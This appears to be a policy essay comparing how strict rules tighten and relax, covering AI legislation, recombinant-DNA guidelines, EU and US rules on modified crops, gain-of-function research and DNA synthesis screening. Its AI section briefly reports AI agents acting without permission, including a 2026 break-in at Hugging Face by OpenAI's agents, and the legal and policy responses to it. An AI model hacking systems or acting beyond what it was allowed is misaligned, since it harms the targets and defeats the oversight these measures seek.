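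Starting modestly also had a downside for California. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models from 2025 and to have yearly audits from 2026. Newsom's officials have now recommended stronger versions of both requirements. If he had signed the bill, both would have been in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They might not have prevented the break-in, since an audit can easily miss a fault in one test environment.

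### Overriding the states

Congress can loosen state rules by passing a federal law that overrides them, which is called pre-emption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from being stricter, or a floor, which lets them be stricter. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and California required it within 24, California's deadline would still apply if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

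Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, and that one state's view of acceptable risk should not govern the whole country. Salib answered that a single state law does not create a patchwork, and that Congress could still override the states later if they passed too many bad laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. Salib was more worried about the timing, noting that language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in four years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

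President Trump took another route that December, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration still has to persuade judges. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets, but SB 53 remains in force.

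More recent proposals in Congress would restrict state laws less. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would have suspended SB 53, but probably not Colorado's law, which covers how companies use AI. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft also required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group still thought it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

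On 23 July the same two members were among the sponsors of a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was meant to set uniform standards and avoid a patchwork. In November Trahan released a revised version. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this version sets a federal floor and treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

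In eighteen months the main proposals went from a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal safety duties, to federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Congress has passed none of them. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced, and the president opposes legislation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would try to push through their own bill in the last weeks of the old Congress.

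### A "morally binding" accord

The president's alternative to legislation is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually called the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, give safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

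The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 30 December, even if the auditor had not yet examined any models.

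Of the measures described here, only the state laws bind developers.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois audit law | Signed July 2026 | Yes, as its duties take effect |
| New York's RAISE Act; Colorado's new law | Apply from 1 January 2027 | From that date |
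| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No |
| California's AB 1 and SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | No |

In 2026 Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that the president continues to oppose, so it looks more like a substitute than a first step, at least while he is in office. It could still lead to something firmer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start, and the voluntary pledges of July 2023 preceded a binding order by only three months, although the White House was already writing that order when it announced the pledges.

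### What the incidents changed

The tightening of late 2026 followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, most notably the attack on Hugging Face. The connection is explicit in some cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack on 16 November. Kuang links Newsom's September order to alarm about rogue AI. In Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asks for new wording on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack.

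Some legislators were already moving towards compulsory audits before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the incidents gave them a stronger argument. Illinois had its audit law two weeks earlier. Obernolte and his colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after the disclosure, but *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to the broader proposal, a draft of which came out in June.

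The proposed limits on self-improving AI have a partly separate cause. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) attribute the rising fear in November to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. Public opinion also favoured action. They cite a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Newsom also had political reasons. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Rubio-Licht (2026) describes how he presented California's plan as an example for a country without federal rules.

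The same incidents led to no federal statute. In September, the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent legislation, and Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Two weeks later he announced the voluntary accord. Hanson's argument that disasters tighten rules fits California much better than Washington, where one opponent can usually stop a law.

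Bonta's suit could tighten the rules for OpenAI without a new statute. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal category that long predates AI. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

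Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, voluntary pledges could become partly enforceable, because a state could sue a company that advertised a safeguard and didn't provide it. The signatories of the White House accord would then risk more by breaking it than the president's description suggests.

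## Genetic engineering: laboratory guidelines and modified crops

AI rules are too new to show how strict rules change over decades, but the rules on genetic engineering go back fifty years, and people who think strict rules are easy to relax often cite them. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, accepted strict laboratory conditions in 1976 and were free of most of them by the early 1980s. European law on genetically modified crops also started strict, in 1990, but the EU didn't agree to relax it substantially until 2026.

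### From a pause to a set of conditions

In recombinant-DNA work, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which then copies it. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, so Berg and his colleagues worried that an altered strain might escape and spread.

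About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the riskiest experiments. Their agreement loosened the rule that Berg's group had proposed seven months earlier.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, then made guidelines for recombinant DNA research a binding condition of its grants. The director issued them on 23 June 1976, after public meetings of two advisory committees, according to NIH's draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations but covered only work that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later adopted them, and many companies followed them voluntarily.

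The guidelines combined physical and biological barriers. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. To copy random pieces of human or monkey DNA in *E. coli*, a scientist needed either a P4 laboratory and a strain weakened to the middle level, or a P3 laboratory and a strain whose weakness had been confirmed in animal tests. NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment.

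### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

The first major revision took effect in January 1979. It exempted several classes of experiment, such as those that moved DNA between species that already exchange it in nature. It also greatly eased containment requirements for work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The archivists' introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes this to "a growing realization" that K-12 experiments did not pose the hazards scientists had feared. Fredrickson was director of NIH at the time.

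The next revision, in January 1980, lowered physical containment for some of the remaining K-12 experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), about 80% of all studies used K-12. In April 1982 NIH replaced its outright bans with case-by-case approval. A later version of the rules, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6*, lists exemptions for work with K-12, baker's yeast and two soil bacteria. NIH kept stricter conditions for work with dangerous pathogens.

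Scientists had grown K-12 in laboratories since the 1920s, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA to K-12 was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ, because it lacked too many of the necessary traits.

NIH also ran a direct test, in which its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses, into a weakened K-12 strain and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The living bacteria infected none of the mice. Critics replied that some preparations containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did cause infections when injected, and that results from one virus were weak evidence about others. The experiment did not begin until 1978 because the guidelines required P4 containment for it and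 a local resident sued to stop it.

By then researchers had also done a great deal of ordinary work under the guidelines without any known illness. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 3,000 projects pass without an accident, we can be fairly confident only that the risk is below about one in 1,000 per project, and a risk close to that limit would be far too high if the accident were an epidemic. Knowing why K-12 fails to spread did more to justify the change, because that knowledge applied to experiments nobody had yet done.

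### Who decided and who objected

Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published each proposal for comment, its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. This process had one main veto point, and NIH amended the guidelines about every three months after 1978.

Some scientists and environmental groups, including Friends of the Earth, opposed the relaxations. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had objected to the use of *E. coli* from the start, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer feared that scientists were crossing barriers between species without knowing what purpose they served in evolution. Critics also complained that NIH was regulating research that it paid for and wanted to promote. The government partly addressed this complaint in the 1978 text, which required a broader committee. In December 1978, days before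 the looser rules took effect, the committee gained 14 new members, six of them from outside biology.

In 1979 a majority of the committee recommended exempting nearly all K-12 work, but Fredrickson only lowered the containment requirements and still required experiments to be registered locally. Two years later, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee first supported the idea and then rejected it, partly because many people expected cities and states to write their own rules if the federal ones became voluntary. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already halted some of Harvard's experiments in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them.

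Congress nearly took the decision away from NIH. In 1977 members introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the guidelines to industry, and Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a separate commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed.

The rules on outdoor releases loosened much more slowly. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria that scientists had altered to protect plants from frost. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Scientists first sprayed the bacteria outdoors in 1987, eleven years after NIH had banned such releases.

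### Europe's rules for modified crops

In 1990 the European Community, which later became the EU, adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms. Nobody could plant or sell one without official consent, and companies needed separate consent for each product. A company applied to one national authority, and if another country objected, the decision went to a committee of all the governments.

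The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe from the United States in 1996. That March the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Trust in food regulators was low, and opposition to modified crops spread quickly. The EU approved no new modified crop between late 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing.

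No law imposed this halt, and the text of the 1990 directive didn't change. When a rule forbids everything that officials haven't approved, governments can tighten it just by not ruling on applications.

The EU replaced the directive in 2001 with a stricter one that limited each consent to ten years and required companies to monitor their products after sale. Laws passed in 2003 also required labelling. The EU resumed approvals the next year with a modified sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. Trade pressure helped imports more than farming. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015 the EU let countries ban the cultivation of approved crops, and 17 did so across their whole territory.

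The EU's Court of Justice tightened the rules next, in July 2018. The 2001 directive exempts plants bred using older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation and chemicals, because those methods have a long safety record. The court ruled that the exemption does not cover newer methods, including most gene-editing techniques, which appeared after 2001. A plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation could therefore go on sale without an assessment of its genetic changes, while a plant with one deliberate mutation from gene editing needed full approval. The rules had drifted towards strictness, because legislators wrote the text before the technology existed.

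### The regulation of 2026

National governments asked the European Commission in 2019 for a study of the ruling's effects. In its April 2021 study, the Commission concluded that the law did not suit gene-edited plants, partly because tests often can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025, which they adopted on 17 June 2026.

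The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by changing existing DNA at chosen places or adding DNA from plants that breeders could cross with them. It divides these plants into two categories.

| Subject | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding | All others made with these techniques |
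| Before planting or sale | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation, with less data required for simpler cases |
| Labels | Seeds and other planting material only | Food as well |
| National bans on cultivation | No special right to ban | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Banned | Banned |

A category 1 plant can have deletions of any length, but an edit can replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA. No protein-coding sequence can have more than three such changes, not counting those in non-coding stretches. Longer insertions qualify if they come from the breeders' gene pool and don't interrupt a gene in a new way. The whole plant can have up to 20 changes for each copy of its basic chromosome set, so barley, with two copies, could have 40 changes, and bread wheat, with six, could have 120. A plant that tolerates herbicides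 or produces a known insecticide goes into category 2, however small the change.

Hungary objected that the categories depend on the number and type of changes and ignore the new traits and their risks. This is largely right, though the two excluded traits are an exception. A deletion of any length qualifies for category 1, while a 21-nucleotide insertion does not, even if the deletion alters the plant more. Austria called the criteria scientifically unfounded, and Slovakia objected that shoppers would not be able to identify category 1 food.

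These objections nearly succeeded. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that on 21 April six countries voted against the text (Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) and three abstained (Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany). An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Together the nine have about 34% of the EU's population, and countries with more than 35% can block a law, so Portugal could have blocked this one by joining them.

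According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission must first write detailed rules for the checks. Until the regulation applies, gene-edited plants remain under the 2001 law, so the 2018 ruling will have governed them for almost ten years.

Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders have each gone to court to stop it (GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Announcing Slovakia's suit, its prime minister, Robert Fico, said of the new plants that "we don't know what it could do to people" (TASR's *PM Fico*). The campaign group SAFE (2026) argues that the regulation is unlawful because the court decided in 2018 that such plants are genetically modified organisms. This argument is weak by itself, because the court was interpreting a directive, which Parliament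 and the Council can replace. Slovakia has a better chance if it can show that the regulation breaches the EU treaties, which require a precautionary approach to the environment.

The loosening is also narrower than the dispute suggests. The old law still covers plants with DNA from species that breeders can't cross with them, including the soybeans and maize that caused the original controversy. The regulation states that there is "no indication" that the old law's requirements for these plants need to change.

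### An American loosening that a judge undid

The United States has regulated modified crops since 1987 through the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Its rule applied mainly to plants made using a plant pest, such as the bacterium that engineers often use to carry new DNA into a cell. APHIS amended the rule six times between 1988 and 2005. Most of the amendments made it easier to test or sell a crop, for example by letting a company give notice of a field trial instead of getting a permit. One tightened the rule by requiring permits for field trials of plants that produce industrial compounds.

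In May 2020 APHIS replaced the whole rule. The new version exempted plants with a single change that conventional breeding could have produced, and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. ASPB, a society of plant biologists, reported in its *Policy Update* that the revision followed more than fifteen years of proposals and consultation.

Farming and environmental groups sued. Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture* quotes their complaint that the department was trying to "get out of the regulation business entirely". On 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the rule. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the judge rejected the claim that APHIS had to use its separate powers over harmful weeds, but found that the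 agency had not dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for conventional breeding. The judge did not find that the exempted crops were dangerous.

At least 99 plants that APHIS had exempted before the ruling kept their status, partly because the judge did not want to disrupt them. For new plants, APHIS restored the old rule in stages over three months. Its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* lists the date on which it restarted each procedure, the last on 3 March 2025.

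The annulment tightened the rules for some developers but could loosen them for others. Under the restored rule, a gene-edited plant with no DNA from a plant pest can escape regulation altogether. The 2020 rule covered such plants unless they qualified for an exemption, so a developer who had made several edits could be better off after the annulment.

The government still had no permanent replacement by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the department was working under the earlier regulations and planned to issue an interim rule that year. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, APHIS had intended to issue it in March, with comments to follow in May. In May it asked the public for information instead. The government's later agenda lists a proposed rule with new exemptions, which normally needs public comment before it can take effect.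 Companies are meanwhile using the old procedures. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one such petition, which APHIS announced on 9 November.

### Why the laboratory rules loosened faster

Institutions alone don't seem to explain the difference. NIH's director could change the guidelines after taking advice, while the EU needs three institutions to agree. But the EU also has rules for laboratories, and it relaxed those much sooner than its rules for modified crops.

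| | Laboratories | Fields and food |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strict conditions in 1976, major relaxation in 1979 | Releases banned in 1976, first field tests in 1986; crop rule eased from 1988, but the 2020 revision annulled |
| European Union | Directive in 1990, relaxed in 1998 | Directive in 1990, tightened in 2001 and 2018, partly relaxed in 2026 |

The EU adopted its laboratory directive and its directive on releases on the same day in 1990. In October 1998, just as crop approvals were stopping, the Council cut the paperwork for low-risk laboratory work. The same governments loosened one rule while tightening the other, so the number of veto points can't be the whole explanation, though it helps explain why the EU took eight years to loosen its laboratory rules and NIH took three.

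Public opinion accounts for much of the rest. Few people came into contact with bacteria from research laboratories, and the early products were medicines. Genentech, a Californian company, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. Modified crops, by contrast, entered the general food supply, and their main benefits went to farmers and seed companies. Soybeans that tolerate weedkiller, for example, offered little to shoppers in Germany.

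The strict crop rules also created supporters. Organic farmers and food companies built businesses on being free of modified ingredients, and they would have to pay to keep edited crops out of their supplies. The German breeders now suing the EU belong to that group. Nobody earned a living from the laboratory guidelines. The scientists who had to follow them wanted them relaxed, and other scientists made up much of the committee that advised on the change. Business interests in Europe were mixed, since livestock farmers wanted cheap imported feed and seed companies wanted approvals. By June 2026 the group wanting looser rules had grown. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 food and farming organisations welcomed the new law.

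Evidence of safety mattered too, though less than one might expect. The NIH guidelines avoided regulatory fog because they allowed most experiments to go ahead under precautions, so scientists kept learning about the risk while the rule was in force. European farmers grew so few modified crops that regulators learned little from them. But Americans had planted them widely since 1996, and in 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 groups, concluding that such crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. Even so, EU law on these crops hardly changed. More safety data could not settle the arguments over labels, patents and control of the seed supply, which were about what people wanted from farming.

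### What Asilomar can support

The laboratory guidelines show that strict rules can be loosened. NIH adopted strict rules when the risks were very uncertain, learned that the main fear was exaggerated, and relaxed the rules within three years. It did so while critics still objected, and it kept some controls.

The case is much weaker evidence that strict rules are easy to relax. The full pause covered two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months, and the guidelines that followed allowed most research. Those guidelines were conditions on grants, and one official could amend them. The danger was also unusually easy to study, because nearly everyone used the same bacterium and could test whether it survived. Scientists can't learn as quickly about a hazard that appears only after wide use, or that changes with each new product.

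The case is famous partly because the fear turned out to be exaggerated. If the mice in the polyoma experiment had fallen ill, NIH would probably have kept its rules or tightened them, and nobody would cite Asilomar as an example of rules that were easy to loosen. That would still have been a good result, since rules based on evidence should stay strict when the danger is real.

The speed also depended on Congress's failure to pass Kennedy's bill in 1977. The bill would have put the research under a separate commission by federal statute, and Fredrickson could not then have relaxed the rules on his own authority in January 1979. Many of the scientists who lobbied against the bill had supported the precautions, but they did not want Congress to write into law rules that they expected to revise.

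## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

NIH relaxed its recombinant-DNA guidelines once scientists learned that the main fear was exaggerated. Scientists don't agree on whether the same is true of experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and US policy on these experiments has changed direction four times since 2012.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Scientists do this research to anticipate how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics fear that an altered germ could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could misuse the published results.

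Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, a specialist in health security, used records of past infections among staff in secure American laboratories to estimate that one laboratory working for one year on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus would have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At 0.05% a year, ten such laboratories working for twenty years would have nearly a 10% chance of starting one. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does this kind of work, allowed for his own laboratory's extra precautions and calculated a risk of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Depending on which estimate regulators accept, they could justify banning the work or find little reason to regulate it at all.

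### The sequence since 2012

The dispute became public in late 2011, when it emerged that Fouchier's team and another in Wisconsin had each made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

| Date | Step | Trigger | Projects affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 39 flu researchers pause their own work | The bird flu experiments | No count | Tighter |
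| January 2013 | The researchers end the pause | A year of debate and new safety rules in several countries | No count | Looser |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses new funding for some work on flu, SARS and MERS | Accidents at government laboratories | 21, of which NIH later exempted 10 | Tighter |
| December 2017 | NIH ends the pause, and the health department reviews projects case by case | A long official study of risks and benefits | Three reviewed by 2021 | Looser |
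| May 2024 | The White House issues a broader review policy, to start in May 2025 | COVID-19 and criticism of the 2017 system | None at NIH, which withdrew it | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to "dangerous" gain-of-function research | COVID-19 and a change of government | More than 40 suspended | Tighter for those projects |
| July 2026 | The White House bans federal funding for such research and creates an outside review board | The 2025 order | The suspended projects stay suspended | Tighter |

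(The government also issued policies in 2012 and 2014 on "dual-use" research, meaning work that could do harm if someone misused it. Those set up reviews for a short list of pathogens and were separate from the two pauses.)

The pauses took longer to end than to start. The 2014 accidents, including mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, came to light that summer, and the White House paused funding by October. The pause lasted 38 months. An official can stop funding with a letter, but restarting it requires agreement on which experiments are safe enough.

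### What the pauses stopped

Virologists complain that each pause covered work that had little to do with starting pandemics. The 2014 pause halted work on adapting the MERS virus to infect mice, so that researchers could test treatments on them. NIH eventually exempted almost half of the paused projects, which suggests that the pause was too broad at first.

The 2025 suspensions drew the same complaint. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. In a letter to the White House, NIH flagged 172 further awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But the order's definition included making a germ resistant to treatment, and much ordinary research examines how drugs stop working.

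These examples show that officials chose badly which experiments to restrict, but not that the most dangerous experiments were worth doing. The virologists' case for those experiments is weaker because the benefit is hard to trace. A vaccine developer rarely depends on one experiment, and nobody can identify an outbreak that a paused project would have helped to prevent.

### What the review missed

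Critics of the 2017 system thought it barely restricted anything. A project reached the health department's panel only if the funding agency first judged that it was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. Only three projects reached the panel in about four years. The number may be small because researchers were avoiding dangerous work or because NIH staff were not referring it.

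A case that NIH described to Congress in 2021 supports the second explanation. Using NIH money passed on by the American group EcoHealth Alliance, a Wuhan laboratory had tested an altered bat coronavirus that made mice sicker than the original did. NIH had not referred the project for review, because nobody had shown that the original bat viruses could infect people. (It also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.) The exclusion followed the text of the policy, but a review is meant to anticipate surprises like this one.

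The panel was also secretive. It approved two bird flu projects in 2018, but the public did not learn of the approvals until a journalist reported them the next year. The department would not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that taxpayers were not told why they were funding experiments that could endanger them. Confidentiality can protect unpublished ideas and shield reviewers from harassment, but it also kept outsiders from judging how carefully the panel had reviewed the projects.

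### Two days in May 2025

The 2024 policy was meant to fix much of this. Officials had started reviewing the old rules in early 2022, more than three years before the new ones were due to apply. According to NIH (2025), the policy would have extended dual-use oversight to all pathogens in the highest risk group and most of those in the second-highest. Institutions would have had to assess the risks and benefits of each covered project, and NIH would have had to approve a plan to reduce the risks before work began or continued.

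NIH planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed his order the day before. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research (*Implementation Update*, 2025). It promised a replacement policy within 120 days, but the White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

During that time the rule was stricter for some researchers and looser for others. In June 2025 NIH ended support for projects that met the order's definition in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended all others that met it. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reported that grantees had until 30 June to identify any work that the agency had missed. But the rule was looser for laboratories whose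 pathogens only the 2024 policy would have covered and whose experiments fell outside the order's definition. They would have needed an approved safety plan from 6 May, but after 7 May they no longer did. This loosening was not apparent from the order's language.

### A ban that awaits its instructions

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and covers any biological agent. It names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If the research only might produce such an outcome, a new board reviews it first.

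Suppose a team wants to study how a bacterium responds to a drug, and the experiment might produce a resistant strain. The board must make sure the team changes the experiment to keep it outside the banned category. Under the policy, officials should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so two reviewers could reasonably classify the same proposal differently.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The penalties make her concern plausible. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the scientist's institution may be penalised too. Someone unsure whether a project is banned has good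 reason to choose another subject, which would make the rule stricter in practice than its text.

The policy partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. The board must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. The board is less independent than the separate agency that Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly proposed, because the funding agencies set up the board and make the final decisions. The ban also applies only to federal money, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

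The agencies had until 18 October to create the board and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes still had no NIH guidance on the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the board are in place. The projects can then go to review, and some may resume. The delay therefore prolongs the strictest part of the 2025 order and postpones the new checks on everyone else.

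### A cycle with a rising floor

The pauses look like a cycle, since the first two ended and the third is due to give way to review, but the rules left after each one seem to be getting broader. Before 2012 the US government had no special funding review for these experiments. After the first pause it reviewed certain bird flu proposals, and after the second it reviewed work on any pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The third pause is due to leave a ban and a review that covers all biological agents. This pattern resembles the weaker kind of ratchet that Robert Higgs described.

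The trend is clearer in the written rules than in laboratory practice, because the 2017 review examined so few projects. It is also easy to reverse. Nearly all of these rules are conditions that the executive branch sets on federal grants, and the 2025 order showed how quickly a new president can discard a predecessor's policy. That president wanted a stricter rule, but another could use the same procedure to adopt a weaker one.

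The long safe periods did little to loosen the rules. The government ended the 2014 pause after its advisers assessed where the danger lay and concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It replaced the pause with a new review system. The loosening did not result from a change of party either, since the Obama administration wrote the guidance for the 2017 system and the Trump administration put it into effect.

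### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy desktop machines that make it on site. Screening means checking whether an order matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and the government.

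Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice, and the health department's 2010 guidance was not binding. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for that rule, partly because AI might help people design dangerous sequences. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the screening rule within 90 days.

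The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The largest change is government testing of the screening systems. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now do this testing, whereas the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations.

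NIH handled this transition better than the one for pathogen research. It kept its existing screening requirements in force until the new ones apply, in July 2027 for DNA and October 2027 for machines. That avoided a formal gap in the requirements, although suppliers had little reason to invest in meeting a standard that the government had promised to replace.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but doubted its reach. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected to the exemptions for short sequences and for customers without federal funding. Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover existing desktop machines. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verification real progress, but noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no assured funding.

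Unlike the rules on pathogen research, screening rules have become stricter at each main step, with much less opposition. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to support from both parties and from industry, along with biosecurity incidents. Companies that screen have a commercial reason to support a rule for the whole market. It protects the public, but it also stops competitors from undercutting them by skipping the expense of screening. Screening also delays most legitimate orders only slightly, while a gain-of-function ban can end a scientist's project.

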